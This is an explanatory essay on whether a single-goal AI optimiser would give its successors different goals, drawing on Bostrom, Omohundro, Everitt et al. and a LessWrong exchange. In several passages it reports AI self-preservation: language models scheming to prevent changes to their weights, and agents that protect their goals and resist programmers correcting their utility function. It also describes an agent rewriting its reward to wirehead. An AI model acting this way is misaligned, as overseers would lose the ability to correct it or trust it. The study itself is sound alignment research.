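# Would an Optimiser With One Goal Create Successors With Other Goals?

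## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, usually expect an agent with a single goal to give that same goal to any agent it builds. The reasoning seems obvious. If an agent's only goal is to make paperclips, a helper with the same goal will work toward it without persuasion, while a helper with a different goal will eventually use metal or electricity for something else.

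Suppose, though, that the paperclip mind has to staff a distant mine it can rarely inspect, or that another mind wants only a complete map of one branch of mathematics and needs researchers to help draw it. Each mind must decide what its helpers will want. Could either achieve its own goal better by building helpers that want something else? If so, would the result be a population with diverse values, or only tools with odd habits?

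Theorists take minds like these seriously because of the orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), argues for this thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. On that view, a very intelligent agent could have a very silly goal and would use all its intelligence to choose its successors. A "successor" here is any agent that a maker creates to act for it or after it, including a changed version of itself.

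### Goals and utility functions

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* ("terminal" is another word for final) gives the example of getting into a car, which people do in order to drive somewhere. Someone who enjoys chocolate needs no further purpose for eating it. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* points out that one thing can be valuable in both ways at once. A thing can also be a means for one agent and an end for another, and most of the proposals about successors depend on this.

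Decision theorists represent an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule U that assigns every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. When the agent can't be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the action's expected utility:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

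Say the paperclip mind's utility is the number of paperclips that ever exist. It can run a machine that will certainly make 1,000, or start a project with a one in a hundred chance of making 200,000 and otherwise none. The machine's expected utility is 1,000 and the project's is 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000. So the mind starts the project, even though the project will almost certainly make no paperclips.

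The question about successors can now take a more exact form. A maker with utility function U chooses among possible successors, each with some utility function V of its own, and picks the V for which

E[U | the successor pursues V]

is highest. The usual expectation is that V = U comes out on top, or at least ties. The maker scores every candidate by U alone, so a maker that picks a different V has had no change of heart. It has found that a mind aiming at V will bring about more of what U measures. (A maker that tries to copy U and botches the job also ends up with a successor that wants something else, but that is an accident, and a different subject.)

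An optimiser can have one utility function and many goals. A commenter in the discussion covered later in this section gives the example of a designer who cares about a vase's weight, strength, cost and radius, and combines them into one number to "optimise" the design. From here on, "single-objective optimiser" means an optimiser that has one final goal, usually about the future state of the world, and accepts any means to it.

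People also call such an agent ruthless because it will use any means. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the mechanism in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The agent has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. This search tends to turn mild aims into alarming ones, so that "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes is concerned with how such an agent would treat people, but the agent would also be willing to build any kind of mind that served its goal. A ruthless optimiser would have good reason to build a kind successor if that successor would produce more paperclips than a ruthless one.

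Value diversity here means a difference in final goals. A thousand minds that all want paperclips have no value diversity, though they may include miners, metallurgists and lawyers who know different things and disagree about the price of steel. People use the word "values" in two senses. A comment under the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* (2025) distinguishes the strategies by which an animal or a traditional culture survives from goals that need not have anything to do with survival. Differences in survival strategy alone do not count as value diversity in this report.

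### Changing, replacing, helping

People often confuse three ways an optimiser can produce a mind with a new goal. It can change its own goal, build a replacement and retire, or build helpers that work alongside it.

The three cases differ in whether anyone with the original goal remains to object. When an agent rewrites its own goal, the rewritten mind makes every later decision, and nobody who wants the original goal remains unless the agent has left a copy or some other safeguard. A maker that builds a replacement is a little better off because it can test the new mind while it still exists and has the original goal, but once it retires, its position is the same. A maker that builds helpers remains and can check their work, correct them or shut them down, though a helper with its own goal may come to want the maker's resources. An argument for building a helper with a different goal may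 therefore not support a maker changing its own goal.

A helper's goal can differ from its maker's in a shallow way or a deep one. The difference is shallow when the helper's goal is a subtask of the maker's. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. The baker has no cocoa powder, so getting some becomes a goal. That goal has unstated limits, such as not breaking the eggs in the rush to the shop, because the cake needs them.

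A helper that fetches cocoa for the sake of the cake will respect those limits too, and will stop if a neighbour turns out to have cocoa to spare. It shares the maker's final goal, though it has its own errand. A helper that wants cocoa for its own sake has an intrinsic interest, meaning a final goal in something the maker values only as a means. It may well fetch more and better cocoa, but it won't care about the eggs and will keep fetching after the cake is finished. Only this second kind of helper adds to value diversity.

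### How Salamon and Byrnes came to the question

The question in this form comes from an exchange on the forum LessWrong around the start of 2025, under the post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*. In it, Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, asks what minds turn into as they get smarter. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few simple axioms behaves as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. Salamon uses "VNM-agent" in a stronger sense than the theorem does, to mean an entity with a fixed utility function that always picks the option with the most expected utility and stays that way forever unless something interferes with its circuitry.

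Language models sometimes act a bit like that, for instance when they scheme to prevent changes to their own weights. Salamon wondered whether they were converging on what any smart mind would become or only mimicking human predictions about AI. She guessed that there may be several simple mathematical patterns for being a mind, each of which reinforces itself for a while in minds that take it as a model. As another pattern, she tentatively suggested an economy, which has no fixed utility function and still gets better at steering the world. She knew of no mathematics for how an economy protects itself from thieves and invaders, or for how a VNM-agent keeps new goals from taking over bits of its processor, so she thought the two examples might be even in this respect.

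Byrnes, in a comment under the post, suggested asking what an agent cares about instead of talking about VNM-agents. He thought any smart mind must care somewhat about the future but may also care about following norms or being helpful, and he expected many such desires to survive reflection. He saw competition as a problem, because other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete agents that don't. He called this self-evident, since one can take "outcompete" to mean having more effect on how the distant future turns out. For example, an AI that cares only about future paperclips will make more of them than an AI that also wants humans to remain in control.

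"I am not sure about that!" Salamon replied. She suggested that agents that care only about the distant future might, as part of their optimising, create other agents that care in different ways. The original agents would then have had the most effect on the future, as Byrnes said, but they would not have outcompeted anyone in the ordinary sense, because the minds that filled the future would be unlike them. She used the mathematics example to show how this could happen: the maker creates researchers with a general interest in mathematics because supervising them takes resources.

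Salamon's reply does not challenge Byrnes's definition of "outcompete", only the picture of the future that came with it. If the word means "have more effect", Byrnes's claim is close to true by definition, but it no longer implies anything about what sort of minds will exist. To predict a future full of ruthless optimisers, one must also assume that ruthless optimisers make more ruthless optimisers, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

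In reply, Byrnes sorted Salamon's reasons under Bostrom's existing list of situations in which an agent serves its final goals by changing them. He doubted that the practical reasons would matter as much to powerful AI as to people, since an AI should be able to modify itself in ways people can't ("there's no magic-bullet super-Adderall for humans"). Salamon agreed that an AI could modify itself, but guessed, without much confidence, that self-control would still take effort. Checking a proof may still be easier than finding one, however a mind modifies itself. And a mind that thinks in order to discover things can't fully anticipate what it will discover, so it may not be able to guarantee that the discoveries won't change its goals.

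### The assumptions behind the standard picture

Salamon's reasons for doubt were a list that she had written elsewhere in the same thread. A commenter had said that Dutch-book arguments were a pretty good reason to be VNM-rational. A Dutch book is a set of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that together leave it worse off for certain, like paying for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and then for another one straight back. Salamon answered that the VNM theorem rests on assumptions that may not be good enough approximations for the world we are in:

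- (1a) The agent can choose anything it likes without risk of losing control of its hardware. Rulers who choose unpopular policies sometimes lose office, and people who take up a diet sometimes lose control of themselves.
- (1b) Keeping that control costs nothing. A company that hires brilliant young scientists often pays a steep overhead if it also wants to be sure they won't disrupt its goals.
- (1c) The agent can't gain resources by changing who it is, for example by adopting the ethics that its prospective friends would like it to have.
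- (2) The agent's preferences obey the independence axiom.
- (3) The agent cares only about the external world and has no preferences about the process by which it decides.
- (4) The agent can refer accurately to the outside world, so that it can choose actions by the real outcomes it wants. In practice it is hard to build a mind that aims at actual diamonds, and people's maps of one another are always too small.

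The independence axiom says that an agent that prefers B to A must also prefer "C with probability p, otherwise B" to "C with probability p, otherwise A". Scott Garrabrant, whose work Salamon cites, rejects the axiom in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* with the example of a married couple. Alice would like to live in Atlanta and Bob, who feels more strongly, in Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston. But there is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They agree to go to Atlanta if the offer falls through, because Bob already gains so much in the worlds where it comes. This breaks the axiom, because adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference. Yet nobody could exploit them by offering, once the job is gone, to move them to Boston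 for a penny. They would refuse, because they still think their agreement is fair.

Unlike a couple, a paperclip mind is supposed to be a single agent. Salamon suggested that a mind may be a society of small agents that stay together only if they treat one another fairly, and that this might remain true even after a lot of reflection if the mind keeps adding new creative processes that it doesn't want to spend the resources to supervise fully. A maker could then start out as a single-goal maximiser and, by building helpers, become part of a larger system that doesn't maximise a single goal.

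Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the list. He said that the VNM axioms rely on only one item from it, the independence axiom, and that the rest seemed to him entirely compatible with them. Salamon answered that the axioms describe an agent with preferences over gambles, which she found hard to interpret without a persistent mind that assigns probabilities, can think about the outcomes it cares about, and acts on its preferences. She asked whether Habryka meant that there was a new utility function at every moment, with outcomes that could include how the agent runs its internal processes. She explained that she had been asking what an agent needs in order to base its choices on the external consequences it expects, and she thought they were probably talking past each other.

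Habryka's objection looks right about the theorem, which shows that a utility function can represent a set of preferences. Nothing in it concerns hardware or the resources needed to stay in control. But the theorem is also too weak to support the usual expectation about successors. Rohin Shah illustrates this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any agent counts as a perfect maximiser if we give each action a utility of 1 when the agent would take it after the history so far and 0 when it wouldn't. *There are no coherence theorems* goes further and disputes that arguments from exploitation force agents to maximise expected utility at all. Even if an agent does maximise it, the axioms don't determine what that agent should build. That depends on the kind of facts Salamon listed, such as what resources it takes to control other minds and how rivals will react to them.

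Two of her items, however, describe minds that are not single-objective optimisers: those with preferences about process (3) and those that behave like Garrabrant's couple (2). If such minds create successors with varied goals, that tells us little about what a ruthless optimiser would do. The other four can apply even to a mind that wants only paperclips. It can still lose control of its hardware, use a lot of resources to keep its helpers obedient, meet rivals who would deal more generously with a different sort of mind, or aim for paperclips and end up with something else.

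## Why a single-minded agent would normally give its successors its own goal

Suppose someone offers the paperclip mind an upgrade that would make it want staples instead. It would decline, even though it would be content with staples after the upgrade. It makes the decision while it still wants paperclips, and it can foresee that its future self would make hardly any.

Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2008 in an account of the "basic drives" that he expected almost any advanced AI to have. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions keep working toward it, so it will protect the goal from changes. Bostrom took up the idea and named it goal-content integrity, but avoided the word "drive", which suggests an urge that an agent might feel and sometimes resist. Most people have a good reason to file a tax return but no drive to do so. In the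 same way, the paperclip mind can have a reason to protect its goal without being fond of it. It only has to predict how many paperclips there will be with the upgrade and without it, and compare the two. Philosophers still treat this reasoning as standard. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that a rational paperclip maximiser will, by default, want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals.

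The argument applies only to final goals, because an agent will drop an instrumental goal as soon as it finds a better way to get what it wants. It also applies to successors as much as to the agent itself. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself and switch bodies has little reason to care which copy or body survives, as long as something goes on pursuing its goal. To such an agent, a successor with the same goal is as good as its own survival.

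### Why no other goal can do better

Omohundro and Bostrom compare keeping a goal with losing it, but a maker designing a successor can choose among a huge number of possible goals. Under a few assumptions, a short proof shows that no other goal is a better choice than the maker's own. As before, U is the maker's utility function and V is the successor's. A policy specifies what the successor will do in every situation it might meet.

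1. The successor can carry out any policy in some set. It is equally able whatever it wants, so the set is the same for every V.
2. The maker's payoff depends only on what the successor does. Each policy therefore has a fixed value to the maker, E[U | policy], whatever goal led the successor to choose it.
3. A successor with goal V chooses the policy in the set that has the highest E[V | policy].
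4. A successor with goal U chooses the policy in the set that has the highest E[U | policy]. The V-successor had to choose from the same set, so its policy can't be worth more to the maker.

Suppose the distant mine can run in three ways, which yield enough iron for 500, 800 or 1,000 paperclips. A manager that wants paperclips will choose the way that yields 1,000, while one that loves digging will choose whichever way involves the most digging. The maker can't gain by putting the manager that loves digging in charge. It loses nothing if the way with the most digging also yields 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise it loses 200 or 500.

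The proof does allow a tie between the maker's own goal and any other goal that leads to the same choices. But those choices have to match in every situation the successor may meet. The digger may do as well as a paperclip lover until the maker has plenty of iron and needs someone to bend it. A maker that can't foresee everything is safest giving its successor its own goal, which leads to the right choices in every case.

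For a different goal to win outright, the maker's payoff has to depend on V in some way that the proof leaves out. There are four openings of this kind:

- Other agents react to V. If trading partners can see what the successor wants, they may treat it differently even when it behaves in exactly the same way.
- V is cheaper to store, compute or install than U, and the maker can spend what it saves on paperclips.
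- The successor is too limited to find the best policy for U, and comes closer to that policy by aiming at something else.
- Keeping the successor on course requires supervision, and a successor with goal V requires less of it.

A successor that truly shared its maker's goal wouldn't need supervision. If the maker can't be sure that its successor will share the goal and keep it, it has to compare an imperfect copy that it must supervise with some other mind that it can leave alone.

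An opening only gives a different goal a chance. What the maker gains through it must still exceed what it loses because the successor is aiming elsewhere:

gain from the opening > E[U | best policy for U] − E[U | best policy for V]

Suppose the digger's favourite way of running the mine yields iron for 950 paperclips, while a supposed paperclip lover would produce iron for 1,000 but need supervision that uses up the equivalent of 80. The maker would end up with 950 paperclips if it chose the digger and 920 if it chose the paperclip lover, so it should choose the digger. If supervision used up only 30, it should choose the paperclip lover.

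These four openings organise the arguments in the following sections, beginning with the situations in which Bostrom himself thought an agent might change its final goal. (The list leaves out makers that care directly about what their successors want, since their goals aren't only about the outside world.)

### When goal preservation holds as a theorem

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and looked for agents that would break it. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. Each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the policy or utility function that it will have at the next step. This is generous to the agent, which can rewrite itself however it likes at any time. At each step it receives a utility u between 0 and 1, and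 it discounts the future by a factor γ, so that its total is

u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …

Whether the agent keeps its goal depends on which utility function it uses to score future outcomes and which policy it assumes will choose its later actions.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy or its later one | Wants to change its goal |
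| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | May change its goal by accident |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Keeps its goal, or an equivalent one |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. The interface has a bug that lets the AI type a command replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will type the command and then score 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can get. If γ is 0.9, that total is 10, while an agent that earned an average of 0.5 by playing chess would get 5. After typing the command, the hedonistic agent has no interest in chess and, in the worst case, cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score.

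An ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, even if it changes its own code. It expects the same future whether or not it types the command, so it might do either. It could therefore ruin itself without wanting to. Self-modification can also be accidental, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer.

A realistic agent foresees that a future self that is always satisfied will play terrible chess. It judges that future by its present utility function, so it does not use the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent later adopts will be as good as its original one, judged by its original utility function. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would respond worse to some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so the new policy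 has a lower expected utility than the current one. An optimal agent won't choose it, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

Realistic agents can still adopt faster code, or even a new utility function, as long as they will act equally well in the situations they actually reach. These are the same ties as in the proof about successors.

Hibbard (2012) had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* that, under some usual assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions won't choose to. As Everitt and colleagues explain, Hibbard proved only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. That is also true of ignorant agents, for which not modifying themselves is one of many acceptable choices. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, so it applies even if the agent breaks ties at random.

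The theorem is strong partly because its assumptions exclude all four reasons an agent might have to give its successors a different goal. Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, which rules out rivals that can see its goal and respond. In the model, no goal requires more resources than another, the agent finds the optimal policy without effort, and nobody needs supervision. The agent also knows exactly which of its actions will modify it. The theorem therefore can't settle what an agent would do in a world with rivals and limited computing power.

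Under those assumptions, though, the agent keeps its goal even when its designers would rather it didn't. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist programmers who want to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent will have an incentive to become one that doesn't learn.

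### The ally principle

Political scientists who study delegation have a similar rule, which they call the ally principle. A legislature that hands decisions to an agency, or a president who appoints officials, should choose the agent whose goals are closest to their own.

Suppose the result of a policy is x = d + ω, where d is the decision and ω is a fact about the world that the agency knows and the legislature doesn't. The legislature wants x to be 0 and suffers a loss of x² if it isn't. The agency wants x to be b. Since the agency knows ω, it sets d = b − ω and gets the result it wants, which leaves the legislature with a loss of b². If the legislature decides for itself, its best choice is to set d to minus the average of ω, and its expected loss is the variance of ω.

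If that variance is 9, the legislature should delegate to an agency with b = 2, which brings a loss of 4, rather than decide for itself. It can tolerate substantial disagreement in exchange for expertise. But if it can choose among several agencies that all know ω, it should choose the one with b closest to 0.

The condition that the agencies are equally well informed serves the same purpose here as "equally able" in the proof about successors. Politicians must pick from people who already have their own opinions, and a perfect ally may not be among them. But a maker that can design its successor's goal should be able to set b at exactly 0, so the principle ought to apply even more strongly to it.

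### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent should judge a change of goal by the goal it has before the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan and colleagues call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom wants his argument to cover agents with any final goal, however silly, so he can appeal only to means-rationality. But Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to any goal the agent has.

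In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She spends the first day painting and ignores the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so she leaves it half finished. It seems that she never failed to pursue a goal while she had it.

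The obvious objection is that Marian was irrational to ignore the button on the first day, because she still wanted a blue wall and could see that there wouldn't be one unless she pressed it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this and answer that she fails to paint the wall only after she has lost the goal, and that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while the agent still has it.

This answer seems to confuse failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. Someone who wants to catch a train tomorrow and throws away their only ticket tonight is irrational tonight, though the train hasn't left yet. Marian's case would be different only if keeping a goal were unlike every other means. It's hard to see why it would be, since she wants a blue wall and knows that only her continued interest will produce one.

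The argument looks better if having a goal means something weaker than it usually does in this debate. Suppose that an agent cares about its goal only for as long as it has the goal, and is indifferent to futures in which it wants something else. The difference is easy to write down. The usual kind of agent maximises

Σ U_now(what happens at time t)

with the same utility function for every moment, while an agent of the weaker kind would score each moment by the goal it had at that moment:

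Σ U_t(what happens at time t)

If an agent maximised the second sum, it would resemble the hedonistic chess player and have a reason to switch to something easy. Southan and colleagues don't need to claim that agents have such a reason, because they argue only that dropping a goal isn't irrational and don't predict that agents will do it.

The timing problem makes little practical difference for a single-objective optimiser. Such an agent ranks its actions by expected U, and giving up U usually ranks near the bottom, whether or not we call it irrational. The argument is compatible with the fact that an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it. The timing problem has even less force against a maker that builds helpers and stays around, because if its helpers want the wrong thing, the maker will fail at a goal it still has.

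Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. This is a fair demand if the argument is meant to cover every intelligent agent, but an expected-utility maximiser by definition promotes its goal by raising expected U.

### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent, if we knew nothing about what she wanted. Gallow treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Before the draw, we have no reason to expect one outcome to suit her better than another, and knowing how much she likes one outcome wouldn't help us predict how much she likes another. So in a one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either.

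Things change when Sia also has a later choice to make. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or first adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If she cares only about the prizes, she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she already prefers a, so changing makes no difference to her, and half the time she prefers b, so she wants to keep her desires.

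Gallow also considers the possibility that Sia cares about whether her desires change. She may then sometimes want to change them, but she is still more likely to keep them. If she keeps them, she will get whichever of the two prizes she likes better. If she changes them, she will get prize a, however much or little she values that outcome now. She is therefore comparing the better of two outcomes with a single one. If the values of these three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so Sia will keep her desires two times out of three. With ten prizes, she would keep them ten times out of eleven. A maker risks more by giving a successor different desires when the successor will have more to decide.

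Gallow is sceptical about most of Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would seek, and finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. That makes the result on desires more impressive, but it is only a bias and has exceptions. In Gallow's counterexample, Sia has two buttons and currently wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. To keep her current goal, she would have to press the right button every time, and so would never do what she wants. If she presses the left button, her goal changes, but she then presses the right button, which changes it back. Half of her presses are then on the left, so she serves her current goal better by letting it change.

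Gallow doesn't know how to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face, and so concludes only that in a great many decisions, an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. We can't work out how often real makers would face something like the two buttons by considering random desires, because that depends on what the world is like.

### Goals that change with understanding

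In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI could well change its final goal. People sometimes do, as when someone gives up a political cause to live for their family. Totschnig grants that this doesn't refute the standard view, because its defenders can reply that such people never had a well-defined final goal. The objection Totschnig considers decisive is that the standard view separates an agent's goal from its understanding of the world. An agent has to understand its goal in terms of what it knows, so as it learns more, it may come to understand the goal differently or even stop regarding it as valid.

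Totschnig takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which the paperclip mind has turned all the world's paper and people into small pieces of bent wire. With no paper left and no one to clip it, it is unclear whether these pieces are still paperclips. The mind may never have needed to ask until it became powerful enough for the answer to matter, and its original instructions may not settle the question.

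The computer scientist Louise Dennis replied to Totschnig in the same journal with *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She agrees that AIs may change their utility functions, but thinks this will mainly be because their predictions are imperfect. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality. With an imperfect model, an agent that avoids every action it expects to change its goal might still choose one that does. It might also be short of time and settle for an option that seems good enough.

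Totschnig thinks that an AI's values would guide it in changing its goals. Dennis considers one way to build such an AI, using a hierarchy of utility functions. A higher function, such as serving humanity, selects a lower one, such as making paperclips, and replaces it when there are enough paperclips. A defender of Bostrom would correctly reply that making paperclips was never the system's final goal. The system has changed only its instrumental goal, which everybody expects intelligent agents to do.

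The question about bent wire is harder to dismiss. It gives a maker no reason to want a successor with a different goal, and a careful maker would try to settle it before sending a successor to a distant mine. But the maker can't foresee every such question. Two exact copies at different mines could have different experiences and come to disagree about what a paperclip is, even though their maker gave both of them its own goal.

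## Bostrom's four situations in which changing a final goal serves it

A paperclip mind protects its goal because it expects more paperclips that way. If it ever expected more paperclips from changing the goal, it would have the same reason to change it. Bostrom made this point in the passage that introduced goal-content integrity, where he listed four factors that could lead an agent to alter its final goals on purpose: social signalling, social preferences, preferences about its own goal content, and storage costs. He repeated the list in chapter 7 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom claims that an agent in these situations would fail its present goal by keeping it, which is a stronger claim than Southan and colleagues' argument that dropping a goal isn't irrational.

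An agent can change what it pursues without changing its final goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) recalls an exchange with the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors. Lindenfors asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that a mind that did so was never a paperclip maximiser, and that its goal would have been more like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up".

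### Omohundro's three exceptions

Bostrom was extending a list of Omohundro's. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro (2007) mentioned only some "very obscure" cases in which a utility function refers to itself. In a conference talk in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave three exceptions. He traced them all to the fact that a utility function is a physical thing stored in the agent's hardware, and is therefore part of the world that the agent acts on.

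In the self-referring case, an agent's utility is the total future time during which the utility function inside it has the value zero, so it does best by overwriting that function with zero. Another agent may have a utility function so large that it gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. The last exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent can change its utility function to value retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retribution leaves it worse off, and then show the new function to its enemies. If they believe the change is real, they may leave the agent alone.

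Omohundro found this last case the most interesting. He thought that probably no one would want to design the self-referring agent, and that the storage case was unlikely to come up.

The previous section's proof that no goal can beat the maker's own doesn't apply to any of the three, because in each case the goal itself affects the payoff, not only through the agent's actions.

Bostrom kept the three exceptions and broadened each one. He treated threats as one kind of social signalling, which also includes promises and any other useful impression an agent can make. He replaced the odd example of a function whose goal is to be zero with an agent that wants to become compassionate. He considered the resources needed to process goals as well as those needed to store them, and gave a condition for when deleting goal content is worthwhile. He also added a fourth situation, social preferences,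 in which other agents may simply want an agent to have certain goals.

Bostrom and Omohundro were writing about agents that change themselves, but an agent can sometimes get the same result by building another one. Omohundro noticed this when he considered giving an AI a revulsion against altering its own code. The AI might build proxy agents to do the computations that the revulsion kept it from doing itself.

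### When other agents can see the goal

Social signalling matters when others can perceive an agent's goals and use them to predict its behaviour. Bostrom's example is an agent that misses out on good deals because potential partners can't trust it to keep its side. It might therefore adopt a final goal of honouring its earlier commitments, and let others verify that it has this goal.

Suppose the paperclip mind wants to buy steel on credit. The steel would make 1,000 paperclips, and the mind would pay for it later with electricity that could have made 300. Once the steel has arrived, the mind can make more paperclips by keeping the electricity. The seller can read the mind's goal, so it foresees this and refuses to sell. If the mind first comes to value keeping its promises for its own sake, it gets the steel, pays for it, and ends up 700 paperclips ahead.

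A maker could instead leave its own goal alone and build a purchasing agent that cares about keeping promises. But the seller would then have two minds to worry about. An honest buyer is not much use if its maker can switch it off the day after the delivery and take back the electricity. To get the steel, the maker has to give up some of its power over its own helper. (The game theory of commitment deals with when rivals should believe such arrangements.)

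With social preferences, another party cares about the agent's goal itself. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The captor can read source code, so the maximiser can't fake the change. It rewrites its goal because that leads to more paperclips.

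The captor's promise has the same weakness as the promise to pay for the steel. Once the prisoner cares about ecosystems, the captor may have little reason to maintain the paperclips. But the stakes are so large that the prisoner needs little confidence in the promise. If it gives the captor a one per cent chance of keeping its word, obeying still yields 10¹⁵ paperclips in expectation, compared with roughly none if it refuses.

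Whether the prisoner should obey also depends on its theory of rational choice. Häggström says that the example works under causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects, and under evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. The example seems to fail under functional decision theory, which is newer and more controversial. An agent following this theory asks what its decision procedure should output wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Part of the motivation for the theory is to make agents immune to such blackmail, since a blackmailer gains nothing by threatening a mind that it can predict will refuse.

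Other agents may also have preferences about what a maker's helpers want. A landowner who loves wetlands might let the paperclip mind dig beneath them only if its mining robots love wetlands too. The mind could build such robots while still wanting paperclips itself, a much smaller concession than Häggström's prisoner makes. Bostrom adds that an agent may want to frustrate others' preferences about its goals. A rival that extorts the paperclip mind by threatening paperclips would want it to keep caring about them, so the mind might send a negotiator that doesn't care about paperclips.

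### Goals about goals

An agent may have a final goal about its own final goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. Acquiring that motive directly fulfils part of what the agent wanted.

The equivalent for a maker would be a final goal of having compassionate successors. Such a maker might fill the world with minds unlike itself, but creating them would be its final goal rather than a means to another one. It would therefore not illustrate the puzzle about single-objective optimisers, just as a paperclip maximiser doesn't illustrate it by making paperclips.

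People sometimes change their goals knowingly. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now. Bostrom suggests that they may place a final value on becoming someone who cares about another individual in this way. Or they may want the experiences and social role of a parent, which bring about the change in what they care about.

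On the second explanation, the new goal comes with something the agent already wants. Suppose a mind that wants only paperclips can buy a factory, but the factory's control software will make it fond of factories. It would buy the factory if the extra paperclips outweighed what it would later waste because of that fondness, but it would also pay an engineer to remove the fondness. Few expectant parents would pay to have their future love for their child removed, which suggests that most of them already value the love itself as well as what comes with it. A mind that wants only paperclips can't value its future fondness for factories in that way.

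### The cost of keeping a clause

Bostrom's storage condition applies to part of a utility function. If storing or processing that part costs a lot compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to throw it away. The chance alone isn't quite enough to decide the matter, because an unlikely situation can still be worth preparing for if the stakes are high. With the stakes included, the agent should drop a clause when

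c > p × L

Here c is what the agent could achieve with the resources the clause takes up, p is the chance that the agent will face a decision in which the clause matters, and L is what the agent would lose by making that decision without the clause.

The paperclip mind's goal might include a clause on how to count paperclips made of frozen mercury, which hold their shape only below about −39 °C. Storing and processing the clause uses resources that could otherwise make 50 paperclips. The mind has a one in a thousand chance of ever facing a decision about frozen mercury, and without the clause it would then lose the equivalent of 20,000 paperclips. The expected loss is 0.001 × 20,000 = 20 paperclips, so the mind gains 30 by deleting the clause. If the loss were 100,000, the expected loss would be 100 and the mind should keep the clause. With a loss of 20,000, it breaks even when the chance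 is one in 400.

The mind has to get these estimates right before it deletes the clause, because afterwards it won't care about frozen mercury and so won't recognise a mistake. It may therefore do better to move the clause to a slower archive that uses fewer resources. If archiving loses only 5 paperclips, it beats both deletion, which loses 20 in expectation, and keeping the clause at hand, which loses 50. The mind must still recognise when it needs to look the clause up.

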